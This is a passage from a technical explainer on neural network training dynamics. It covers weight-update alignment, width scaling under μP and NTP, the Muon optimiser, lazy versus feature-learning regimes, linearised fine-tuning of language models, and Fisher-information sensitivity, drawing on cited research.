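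The updates had low stable rank because the hidden vectors and backward signals that form them lay mostly along a few directions. The nonlinear step partly explains this. Two vectors with many independent, normally distributed entries are nearly perpendicular, but replacing their negative entries with zero raises their cosine to about 0.32. The stable rank was also low with tanh, a nonlinear function that keeps negative values, so similarity between the photographs probably contributes too.

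Their second experiment followed whole training runs. They trained networks with hidden layers 16 to 4,096 units wide to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 photographs, taking 10,000 steps on the full set. One series of runs used μP, and the other used neural tangent parametrisation (NTP), under which training becomes lazy in the wide-network limit. At width 4,096, the middle layer's learning rate is 4,096 times smaller under NTP than under μP, but its gradients are 64 times larger because NTP starts with larger output weights. The layer's updates are therefore 64 times smaller under NTP.

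| Comparison of the network before and after training | μP, as width grows | NTP, as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in hidden vectors | Roughly constant | Falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Relative change in weights, spectral norm | Roughly constant | Falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Alignment of the output layer with its input | Becomes roughly constant | Stays near $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

Under μP, the relative change in the Frobenius norm shrank as the networks widened, but the relative change in the spectral norm and in the hidden vectors held steady. Judged by the Frobenius norm alone, the widest networks would seem to have barely changed during training. The theory strictly applies only when the number of training steps is small compared with the width, so its agreement with the results after 10,000 steps surprised the researchers.

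### What changes with large batches

Extending this result from one example to a whole training run requires several assumptions. Updates must not exactly cancel the initial weights or hidden vectors, and the nonlinear step must roughly preserve the size of the numbers it receives. The other examples in a batch must not cancel an example's own contribution to its output, and the batch size must not grow with the width.

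Yang and colleagues checked the first three in the aeroplane-and-car networks and found that the relevant ratios did not shrink as width increased. In one of those checks, an example's own part of the update accounted for only about $1/\sqrt{B}$ of the change in its output, where $B$ is the batch size. With 200 photographs, that is about 7%, so most of the change came from the other examples.

The assumption about batch size is the hardest to reconcile with language models, where every token counts as an example. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, used batches of 1,048,576 tokens to train LLaMA-architecture models whose layers had at most 6,144 inputs. They split the change in one token's output into the part that comes from the token itself and the interference from all the others. If the tokens' vectors are unrelated,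 each other token contributes less than the token itself by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Together, though, the others contribute about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times as much as the token itself, where $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this is 16 times as much.

Kosson and colleagues measure alignment against the Frobenius norm, as $\|\Delta W x\| / (\|\Delta W\|_F \|x\|)$. For a simple model with random inputs, they find that it is approximately

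$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{B} + \frac{\varphi}{1 + \varphi}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the squared size of the gradient that the examples share, divided by the squared size of their individual deviations from it. With a batch of one, the result is about 1. With a million tokens, 4,096 inputs and no shared gradient, it falls to 1/64, the same as for a random matrix. But a small shared part restores much of the effect: if $\varphi$ is just 0.01, the alignment is about 0.10, more than six times the random value.

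Early in training, the gradients from different examples point in very similar directions, because almost any text pushes an untrained network the same way. The gradients become less similar as training continues, so alignment should start high and fall later.

### Alignment in transformers

Kosson and colleagues observed this in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. They measured the ratio of the relative change in a layer's output to the relative change in its weights over one step. In the 4,096-wide example, where a 1.6% change in the weights produces a 100% change in the output, this ratio is 64. In their runs, the ratio was initially high, and higher at greater widths, as the theory predicts, but it soon fell to about 1 at every width and stayed there.

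The updates' alignment fell, but the weight matrix also changes. After enough steps, it consists largely of accumulated updates instead of its random starting values, so it may respond to typical inputs about as strongly, relative to its size, as the latest update does.

Other measurements cover the whole change in the weights since the start of training, which is closer to what someone sees when comparing two saved models. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the accumulated update stretched incoming vectors, as a fraction of its spectral norm. In transformers trained with AdamW, this measure of alignment fell somewhat over about 2,000 batches but hardly depended on width. They conclude that the predictions of wide-network theory hold reasonably well.

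In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) also studied accumulated updates, but measured alignment against the Frobenius norm, as Kosson and colleagues did. They expressed alignment as an exponent, where 0.5 means the layer responds as it would to a random change and 1 means full alignment. In a model that rescales its weights to a fixed length at every step, the exponents started high and settled near 0.5 to 0.6. At the model's width of 1,224, an exponent of 0.6 means a response about twice as large as the response to a random change, whereas full alignment would make it 35 times as large.

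The two results are compatible because the Frobenius norm counts every direction in an update, while the spectral norm counts only the strongest. Suppose an accumulated update in a 4,096-wide layer stretches typical inputs by half its spectral norm and has a stable rank of 100. Its Frobenius norm is then 10 times its spectral norm, so its alignment measured against the Frobenius norm is 0.5 divided by 10, or 0.05. That is about three times the random value of 1/64, but far below the value of 1 for a single example. Haas and colleagues warn that growing rank can distort measurements of alignment based on entry size.

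A third quantity is the alignment of the complete weight matrix, including its random starting values. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* tracked it on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, in transformers with widths up to and beyond 4,096. The alignment began at 0.5, as expected for random weights, and never rose above 0.8 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the output layer, it peaked above 0.9 under μP. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, an alignment of 0.8 makes the response about 12 times as large as that of a random matrix with entries of the same size.

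So training on one example reaches the limit of 64, while large-batch pretraining approaches it only briefly. Over a whole run, the evidence suggests that updates are more effective than random changes of the same Frobenius norm, but much less effective than a single rank-one update. These measurements all come from pretraining, so they do not establish the factor for fine-tuning.

### Learning rates for wider models

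Alignment determines how the learning rate should change with a model's width, $n$. This matters because developers want to find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it, with a known correction, on a large one. If updates stay fully aligned, the size of their entries, and therefore Adam's learning rate, should fall like $1/n$, so a model four times as wide needs a quarter of the learning rate. If updates are aligned no more than chance would produce, the wider model needs half the smaller model's learning rate.

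Shigida and colleagues chose a value in between, $n^{-3/4}$, which reduces the learning rate by a factor of about 2.8 when the width quadruples. This matches the alignment they measured if they give more weight to the early steps, where the loss falls fastest. This scaling transferred slightly better across widths than μP. However, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* reports tens of thousands of runs in which the best results with Adam came from the full $1/n$ reduction in the hidden and output layers, with ordinary initial weights.

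Kosson and colleagues offer an explanation for why a rule based on full alignment works even though full alignment soon disappears. AdamW multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates, and the relative size of each update then depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. The version of μP that works best in practice divides $\eta$ by the factor by which the width grows and multiplies $\lambda$ by the same factor. This keeps $\eta\lambda$ the same, so late in training the wide model's relative updates are as large as the narrow model's.

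On this account, μP reduces the relative updates only at the beginning, when alignment is high, much as a gradual warm-up of the learning rate would. Kosson and colleagues tested this by training wide models without μP but with an extra warm-up that started at one sixteenth of the normal learning rate. The extra warm-up could also make the best learning rate carry over to these models, although it sometimes needed tuning and training was less stable at high learning rates.

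In networks that use ordinary initial weights and one learning rate for all layers, any learning rate that falls more slowly than $1/n$ should, in theory, make the logits blow up as the width $n$ increases. Yet the best rates in practice often fall like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Haas and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the loss function. Language models train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. Its gradient for any logit always lies between −1 and 1, so very large logits do not produce very large gradients, and the hidden layers can continue to learn normally as the logits grow with width. With squared error, the same learning rates make training diverge.

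### Optimisers that control the spectral norm

Some newer optimisers set the spectral norm of an update directly. The best known is Muon, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as the pretraining optimiser of the large language models GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Muon keeps a running average of each matrix's gradients, then replaces that average with a nearby matrix that stretches every direction by about the same factor. This replacement is approximate and works least well on directions that were very weak in the average, so *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked the strengths of these directions in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion weights.

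Unlike the rank-one update from one example, a Muon update acts equally on every input direction. In a 4,096-wide layer, an update that preserves every vector's length has an entry size of 1/64, as large as the initial weights and 64 times that of a rank-one update with the same spectral norm. To give both optimisers' updates the same entry size, *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) sets Muon's learning rate to AdamW's multiplied by the square root of the matrix's longer side, which is a factor of 64 for this layer. A Muon update with an entry size of 0.00024 then changes the layer's response to every input by 1.6%.

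Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, give a reason why such an even update should help when gradients are concentrated in a few directions. If the vectors entering the layer lie mostly along a few directions, even a small step along those directions changes the outputs a lot, so plain gradient descent has to take small steps in every direction. Muon can limit the change along those directions while still updating the others.

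They compare the decrease in the loss that each kind of step guarantees. The guarantee for the spectral step is larger by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{(\text{sum of the gradient's singular values})^2}{\text{sum of their squares}} \div \text{stable rank of the incoming vectors}.$$

The first part, called the nuclear rank, can be large even when the gradient's stable rank is small. Suppose a gradient has one singular value of 1 and a thousand of 0.03. Its stable rank is only 1.9, because squaring each singular value shrinks the contribution of the weak directions, but its nuclear rank is about 500, because the singular values are added together before being squared.

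Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that in small language models, the vectors inside the feed-forward layers had stable ranks far below the maximum of 3,072, while the gradients often had large nuclear ranks. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) reports typical stable ranks of 2 to 4 for such vectors in training with both AdamW and Muon. The formula compares guarantees for a single step, so it does not predict how much faster a whole training run will be.

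Because Muon fixes the spectral norm, its learning rate might need no correction for width. *Extending μP* (2026) derives this result for a version of Muon that includes the factor $\sqrt{m/n}$, and shows the learning rate carrying over between Llama 2 models of different widths. But *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) describes the question as unsettled. In large industrial runs, engineers often derive Muon's learning rate from AdamW's by matching the size of the entries in their updates. If AdamW's rate falls in proportion to $1/n$, Muon's then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a model four times as wide would use half the learning rate instead of the same one.

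Although each Muon step spreads evenly over all directions, the trained weights do not. *NuMuon* (2026) found that the stable rank of weight matrices stayed well below the maximum during pretraining with Muon, though it was somewhat higher than with AdamW in the feed-forward layers. The large Muon-trained models Moonlight and Kimi K2 show the same pattern. This is probably because the weak directions in each step are mostly noise and cancel from one step to the next, while the directions that many batches share add up.

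## When outputs change but internal representations do not

Small changes can add up across the units of a hidden layer just as they do across weights. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has 10,000 units with values of about 1, and each output weight is +0.01 or −0.01. If training changes every hidden value by 0.01, with the same sign as its output weight, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That is as large as a typical initial output, though each hidden value has changed by only about 1%.

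A network's output can change a great deal while it still computes nearly the same internal features from each input, because it can combine them differently. The features themselves can also change, so that a unit that used to respond to edges now responds to wheels. Training that substantially changes the internal representations is called feature learning. The gradients at the starting weights are enough to predict what an update will do if the features stay fixed, but they go out of date during training if the features change.

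### The linearised model and the tangent kernel

The linearised model is the network that would result if the first-order formula were exact:

$$\bar f(w; x) = f(w_0; x) + \nabla f(w_0; x) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

Here $w_0$ is the initialisation. The model is linear in the weights but usually not in the input $x$, because the gradient usually depends nonlinearly on $x$. Each entry of the gradient acts as a fixed feature of the input, and the weight changes are the coefficients that combine these features. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient for the output weights is the list of hidden values, and the gradient for the earlier weights supplies further features.

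The tangent kernel compares two inputs by the dot product of their gradients:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(w; x) \cdot \nabla f(w; x').$$

After a small gradient step on $x'$, the output for $x$ changes by about $-\eta\, L'(f(x'))\, K(x, x')$. The kernel therefore measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. The cosine similarities between factual prompts and their negations, described earlier, are kernel entries divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths.

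If the model is linear in its weights, its gradients never change, so the kernel doesn't either. Liu and colleagues note that, conversely, a kernel that is the same at all weights implies a linear model. Researchers can therefore test for linearity by computing the kernel before and after training.

### When training is lazy

Any smooth model behaves like its linearisation for the first few training steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term lazy training for the less expected case in which the model stays close to its linearisation until training stops. The paper derives a condition for lazy training by comparing two effects of a single gradient step.

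Let $F$ be the loss and $g$ the gradient of the output. Let $C$ be the curvature of the model, the spectral norm of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights). A small step moves the weights by $\eta\|\nabla F\|$, which has these effects:

- The loss falls by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2 / F$.
- The gradient $g$ changes by a fraction of at most about $\eta\|\nabla F\|\, C / \|g\|$.

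Training is lazy if the loss falls a lot before $g$ has changed much, which requires $\|\nabla F\|/F$ to be much larger than $C/\|g\|$. For a squared-error loss $F = \tfrac12 e^2$, where $e$ is the size of the error, $\|\nabla F\|$ is $e\|g\|$. Substituting this and dropping a factor of 2 gives

$$\kappa = \frac{e\, C}{\|g\|^2} \ll 1.$$

To remove an error of $e$, the weights have to move about $e/\|g\|$. The gradient can change by up to $C$ times that distance, or $eC/\|g\|$, and dividing this by the gradient's length gives $\kappa$. So $\kappa$ estimates the fraction by which the features change while the network learns its task. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the Hessian's spectral norm measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest, and training may not move the weights in that direction.

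### Multiplying the output by a constant

Chizat and colleagues then multiply the model's output by a constant $\alpha$. The gradient and the curvature both grow by a factor of $\alpha$, but $\kappa$ divides the curvature by the square of the gradient, so it falls like $1/\alpha$ as long as the initial error stays the same. They keep that error fixed by starting from an output of zero.

A model with one weight $w$ and output $\alpha(w + w^2)$ shows the effect. It starts at $w = 0$ with a target of 1. At that point, $w + w^2$ has slope 1 and second derivative 2, so $\kappa = 2/\alpha$.

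| $\alpha$ | Weight that reaches the target | Change in the slope | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 124% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 2% | 0.02 |

All three models end with the same output. At $\alpha = 100$ the weight moves about one sixtieth as far as at $\alpha = 1$, and the model is very nearly linear over that distance.

The general theorem applies to networks of any width and to models other than neural networks. If the initial output is zero and the loss is divided by $\alpha^2$ to keep training times comparable, the weights move a distance proportional to $1/\alpha$ over a fixed training time. The real and linearised models' weights differ by only about $1/\alpha^2$, and their outputs by about $1/\alpha$. By increasing $\alpha$, a developer could therefore make the weight movement as small as desired without reducing how much of its training task the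 network learns.

Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a network with two layers of weights, no constant terms and a nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero, multiplying all the starting weights by 10 multiplies the output by 100. With these larger weights, training becomes lazier if the initial output is kept small by some other means.

### What lazy training costs

Chizat and colleagues tested how lazy training affects accuracy. In their first experiments, they generated data with a "teacher" network that had three hidden units and trained a larger "student" network to imitate it. Half the student's hidden units began as copies of the other half with opposite output weights, so its initial output was exactly zero.

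With two-dimensional inputs, 15 examples and 20 hidden units, the student fitted the training data almost perfectly from both small and large starting weights. Its units moved to align with the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved and did not align with them when the weights were large. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 hidden units, the error on new data rose with the size of the starting weights and levelled off at the error of the linearised model. Stopping training at the best moment did not remove the difference.

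Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 million in VGG-11, a convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier), made its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs drop and then level off. A second test used VGG-11 widened by a factor of 8 and another convolutional network, ResNet-18, widened by a factor of 7, to give the linearised versions a better chance of performing well.

| Network | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, lazy |
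|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

The last column shows that the lazy networks failed to fit the training photographs, even though they had far more weights than they needed to do so. Chizat and colleagues trace this to the tangent kernel. In the original VGG-11, the strongest 0.2% of the kernel's directions were about ten times stronger than the rest, which makes gradient descent very slow along the weak ones. So part of the gap of 28 to 34 points comes from slow optimisation rather than from the fixed features themselves. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. Two methods with unlearned features reached 82.3% and 84.2%. All three results are much better than 61.7%, but still below those of the standard networks.

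### Is small weight movement the reason?

In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that the tangent kernel of certain networks stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Liu and colleagues reject the common explanation that this happens because the weights hardly move. The second-order terms depend on the total distance the weights move, which stayed at 1 at every width in the earlier calculation.

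They also object to output rescaling as an explanation. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing the target by $\alpha$, which makes $\kappa$ small by making the error small. The networks that Jacot and colleagues studied have initial outputs and targets of about 1, so the error is not small. If $\kappa$ is small in these networks, the curvature must be small compared with the squared gradient.

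Liu and colleagues show why it is, using the one-hidden-layer network from the width calculation above, with $m$ units and a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$ in front. Its squared gradient is an average over the units,

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m x^2\, \sigma'(w_i x)^2,$$

and stays at about 1 however wide the network is. Each $w_i$ affects only its own hidden unit, so the second derivative for any pair of different weights is zero. The Hessian has nonzero entries only on its diagonal:

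$$H_{ii} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\, v_i\, \sigma''(w_i x)\, x^2.$$

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is about $1/\sqrt{m}$.

In the width calculation, 10,000 matched weight changes of 0.01 moved the output by 1. Leaving out constants, each change makes a second-order contribution of at most ½ × 0.01 × 0.01², so all 10,000 together contribute at most 0.005. The second-order terms are therefore negligible, even though the weights have moved a total distance of 1. Liu and colleagues extend the result to deep networks. Within any fixed distance of the starting weights, the Hessian shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

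The two groups disagree less than the dispute suggests, since they use the same criterion and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Chizat and colleagues' analysis of two-layer networks does not rely on rescaling. That analysis bounds the average $\kappa$ by roughly $1/\sqrt{m} + 1/(m\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is now the factor in front of the sum over hidden units. If $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{m}$, both terms vanish as the width $m$ grows. If $\alpha = 1/m$, the second term stays at 1, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. In the teacher–student experiments, the error on new data grew with width under the $1/\sqrt{m}$ factor and stayed fairly close to zero under $1/m$.

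### Two networks whose kernels change

What remains is whether small movement is enough to keep the kernel constant. Liu and colleagues give two counterexamples.

Suppose a very wide network $f$ has a constant kernel $K$, and its output passes through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$. By the chain rule, the new gradient is $\phi'(f)\nabla f$, so the kernel of an input with itself becomes $\phi'(f)^2 K$. Training has to move $f$, which changes the slope $\phi'(f)$ however wide the network is. For example, if $\phi$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1 + e^{-f})$ that turns a logit into a probability, and training raises the logit from 0 to 3, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.045 and the kernel falls by a factor of about 31. The Hessian of the new output also gains a term $\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, which doesn't shrink with width.

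Liu and colleagues tested this on networks with widths from 30 to 1 million, using 60 data points in three classes. They computed one kernel from the logits and another from the probabilities of the same network, so the weights and their changes were identical. In the widest networks, the logits' kernel stayed nearly constant during training, but the probabilities' kernel changed substantially at every width.

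Liu and colleagues are right on this narrow point, because the same weight movement cannot explain why one kernel is constant and the other isn't. A changing kernel also does not prove feature learning, since the hidden layer was the same in both measurements and only the choice of output differed. For a language model, it makes sense to compute the kernel from the logits, before the conversion to probabilities.

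The other counterexample is a wide network with one narrow layer, or bottleneck, in the middle. A single-unit bottleneck is in effect the output of the wide network before it, so many tiny weight changes can together shift its value by about 1. Every unit in the next layer receives this large shift, and the nonlinear steps there respond to it. An internal representation does change here, although no single weight has moved far. Liu and colleagues prove, for one such network, that the Hessian does not vanish as the other layers widen. In their experiments, with 10,000 units in each of the other hidden layers and between 3 and 1,000 in the bottleneck, the relative change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck's width.

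Training can still succeed in both counterexamples. A network with a nonlinear output reaches zero loss quickly if it is wide enough and the slope of $\phi$ stays away from zero.

### Telling the two regimes apart

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes*, places lazy training and feature learning at two ends of one scale. The tutorial analyses a network with three layers of weights and hidden layers of width $n$. Each weight matrix is a fixed multiplier times a matrix of trainable numbers. If training must change the output by about 1 and every layer must contribute, the only remaining choice is how much the hidden vectors change. The total change in these vectors has a length of about 1 at the lazy end and about $\sqrt{n}$ at the other end, which corresponds to μP. The vectors themselves also have a length of about $\sqrt{n}$.

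The table gives the middle layer of such a network at a width of 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

| Quantity | Lazy end | μP end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 0.01 | 1 |
| Size of the starting weights | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in each trainable weight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Relative change in hidden vectors | 1% | 100% |
| Change in the network's output | 1 | 1 |
| Second-order effect on the output | 0.0001 | 1 |

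The trainable numbers change by the same amount in both cases, so the size of the update's entries cannot distinguish them. The relative changes differ, at 0.01% and 1%, but both look small. Multiplying the fixed factors into the weights would also reveal a 100-fold difference, but someone with only the table of trainable numbers would not know those factors.

Karkada also shows that rescaling the lazy network can reach every point on the scale. The rescaling multiplies the output by a number between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and 1 and divides the learning rate by the square of that number. At a width of 10,000, multiplying the output by 0.01 and the learning rate by 10,000 turns the lazy network into the μP one. On this view, the very large values of $\alpha$ that Chizat and colleagues used lie outside the range where training is well behaved, so they had to force the initial output to zero.

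Telling the regimes apart requires running the network on some inputs. The most direct test is to compare the hidden vectors for the same inputs before and after training, as Yang and colleagues did in their width experiments. Chizat and colleagues used a cruder version for networks whose nonlinear step replaces negatives with zero. They compared which units were on for the same test images before and after training, and found 100% agreement in their linearised networks. Other tests are to compare the tangent kernels, or to train the linearised model on the same data and see whether it does as well.

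Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, combined the last two tests on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. They measured the distance between kernels as 1 minus their cosine similarity, which ignores changes in scale. On CIFAR-10, the kernels changed rapidly for about the first 2,000 steps, then kept changing within a narrow region. For instance, the distance from the kernel at step 2,000 rose and then levelled off.

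An earlier hypothesis held that training becomes approximately lazy after its initial phase. Zhou and colleagues tested this by switching from ordinary to linearised training at different points in a run of 10,000 steps. Switching later generally improved the final network's performance on test images, even well after step 2,000, so the small late changes in the kernel still mattered. The pattern is not universal, since LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits, showed no separate phases.

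### Is fine-tuning a language model close to linear?

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain useful features, so it is more plausible that recombining those features would be enough. If the new task resembles what the pretrained model already does, the initial error in the criterion for lazy training is also smaller.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) built a theory on this idea. It counts a training run as lazy if each step changes the output by the first-order amount and the gradients stay close to their values before training. The study covered 14 language tasks, using models pretrained to fill in missing words. Such a model can classify a film review if "It was" is added to the text and the model fills in "great" or "terrible", which is close to its original training task. With prompts of this kind, fine-tuning often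 met both conditions. The theory does not cover the usual alternative, adding a new output layer with random weights, because the initial error is then large no matter how good the pretrained model is.

More recent results are mixed. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites earlier experiments as support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, using low-rank adapters. Training included a penalty, of adjustable strength, for moving the weights away from their starting values. The results below are for classifying sentences as positive or negative.

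| Strength of the pull | Distance moved | KL divergence from the linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The paper presents these results as evidence that the penalty brings fine-tuning closer to its linearisation with little loss of accuracy. The effect is modest, though. A pull of 10 reduced the distance by a factor of 7.5 but the KL divergence by only a fifth, to 0.43. That is still more than the divergence from raising an answer's probability from 60% to 95%. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence was smaller throughout, at 0.21 without the pull and 0.14 with a pull of 10. The linearity of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the task, and the distance moved predicts it poorly. The larger models described earlier, with 7 to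 34 billion weights, stayed much closer to their first-order approximations on the two tasks tested.

One result from reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with these. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual weights during RLVR runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In the main run, a straight line over training time accounted for at least 70% of the variation in most weights. For SFT on the same base model, the typical figure was about 40%. The model's internal values and the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts also followed nearly straight lines.

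This is linearity in time, whereas lazy training requires linearity in the weights. The internal values could move steadily far from where they started and still give a perfectly straight line. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing lazy training when they break down the change in one layer's output. Most of that change came from the old weights acting on changes in the layer's input, and the product of the input change and the weight change was negligible. A nearly linear model would give the same result, but the breakdown leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers.

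Small updates did not explain the straight lines either. Weights that changed by more than 5% followed them about as closely, and so did weights trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times a typical value for RLVR. Wang and colleagues attribute the lines mainly to noise in the rewards, which obscures rare patterns so that the updates consistently follow common ones. Adding artificial noise to SFT raised the typical fit from 43% to as much as 58%. The lines also had some predictive value, since extending the weight changes of the first 300 steps improved the model's score on a mathematics contest up to about the equivalent of step 900. Beyond that, the score fell.

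## Why changes of equal size differ in effect

Within one layer, the effect of a weight update of a given size depends on how closely the update aligns with the layer's input vectors. For a whole network, the Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to a small change to the weights in any direction.

### From a weight change to a KL divergence

Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ when the weights are $\theta$, and let $s_y$ be the gradient of $\ln p_\theta(y)$ with respect to the weights. A small weight change $\Delta$ changes the log-probability by about $s_y \cdot \Delta$. The KL divergence is minus the average change in log-probability, so to second order

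$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx -\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, s_y \cdot \Delta \;-\; \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top \Big(\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, \nabla^2 \ln p_\theta(y)\Big) \Delta.$$

The first sum is zero. Each $p_\theta(y)\, s_y$ is the gradient of $p_\theta(y)$, so together they give the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. In the second sum, $\nabla^2 \ln p$ equals $\nabla^2 p / p - s s^\top$, and the part with $\nabla^2 p$ averages to zero for the same reason. This leaves

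$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top F \Delta, \qquad F = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, s_y s_y^\top.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. For a language model, it is also averaged over the texts that precede the predicted token. For a small step, the divergence is approximately half the average squared change in log-probability, so doubling the step quadruples the divergence. The sensitivity of a direction is $u^\top F u$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction.

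*From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) uses the same expansion to simplify fitted formulas. It calls directions of high sensitivity "stiff" and those of low sensitivity "sloppy", which mean the same as "steep" and "flat" respectively.

### A steep direction and a flat one

Suppose a model has two weights, with sensitivities of 10,000 and 0.01, and $F$'s other entries are all zero. A step of 0.01 in the first weight gives a divergence of ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5. The same step in the second gives ½ × 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.0000005, a millionth as much. To reach 0.5, the second weight would have to move by 10.

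The approximation is exact for some models, such as one that outputs two normally distributed numbers with variance 1, whose means are 100 times the first weight and 0.1 times the second. But in a language model, a divergence of 0.5 is large enough for the omitted higher-order terms to matter.

Steep directions need not line up with individual weights. Consider

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 5000.005 & 4999.995 \\ 4999.995 & 5000.005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

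Each weight on its own now has a sensitivity of about 5,000. Raising both equally has a sensitivity of 10,000, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has a sensitivity of only 0.01, because the two effects almost cancel.

The formula can also be used to limit the size of a weight change, given its effect on behaviour. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a training step causes a divergence of at most $K$, and every direction it uses has a sensitivity of at least $\mu$, then the step's length is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. With $K = 0.5$, this limit is 0.01 for a step confined to the steep direction but 10 for a step that may use the flat one, so a small change in behaviour does not imply a small change in the weights.

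### How uneven real networks are

The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions, including the steepest and the flattest, and each eigenvalue is the sensitivity along its eigenvector. Many researchers instead measure the Hessian of the loss, whose eigenvalues give its curvature. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) notes that the two matrices are equal once a classifier fits its data perfectly. Otherwise they differ, and only the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues.

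*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) summarises studies from 2017 to 2019 that found that most Hessian eigenvalues in large networks lie close to zero, while a few are much larger. The classifier examined in *Optimization and variability can coexist* has as many very steep directions as classes. Its sensitivities in the other directions spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, across many powers of ten.

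The idea of sloppy models came from systems biology. According to *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), some constants in models of protein networks could vary by many orders of magnitude without much effect on the predictions. The paper also links sloppiness to the data, since real inputs vary mostly along a few directions. This link is exact for a linear model with normally distributed errors, where $F$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs $x$, divided by the error variance. The model's predictions then change sharply only when the weights move along directions in which the inputs are large.

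Curvature has been measured in large language models only recently, because a Hessian for 70 billion weights would have 70 billion rows. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) avoided building the full matrix by repeatedly computing its product with a vector, which requires only extra gradient calculations. Ten such steps on a 70-billion-weight Llama model from DeepSeek gave ten curvature values and an estimate of the share of directions with curvature near each value.

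On encyclopaedia text, nearly all directions had a curvature near 0.01. The other nine values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000 and together accounted for less than a billionth of the directions, which would be a few dozen out of 70 billion. Results on news text were similar, with the main group near 0.000001. These counts are rough because the method used one random starting vector and could return only ten values. It also cannot distinguish a perfectly flat direction from a nearly flat one.

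The large negative values mean that the loss curves downwards along some directions, so the model was not at a minimum for these texts. They come from the part of the Hessian that $F$ leaves out. The curvature also depends on the text. In a smaller model, Granziol found several isolated steep directions when the input was real news, but none when it was random data.

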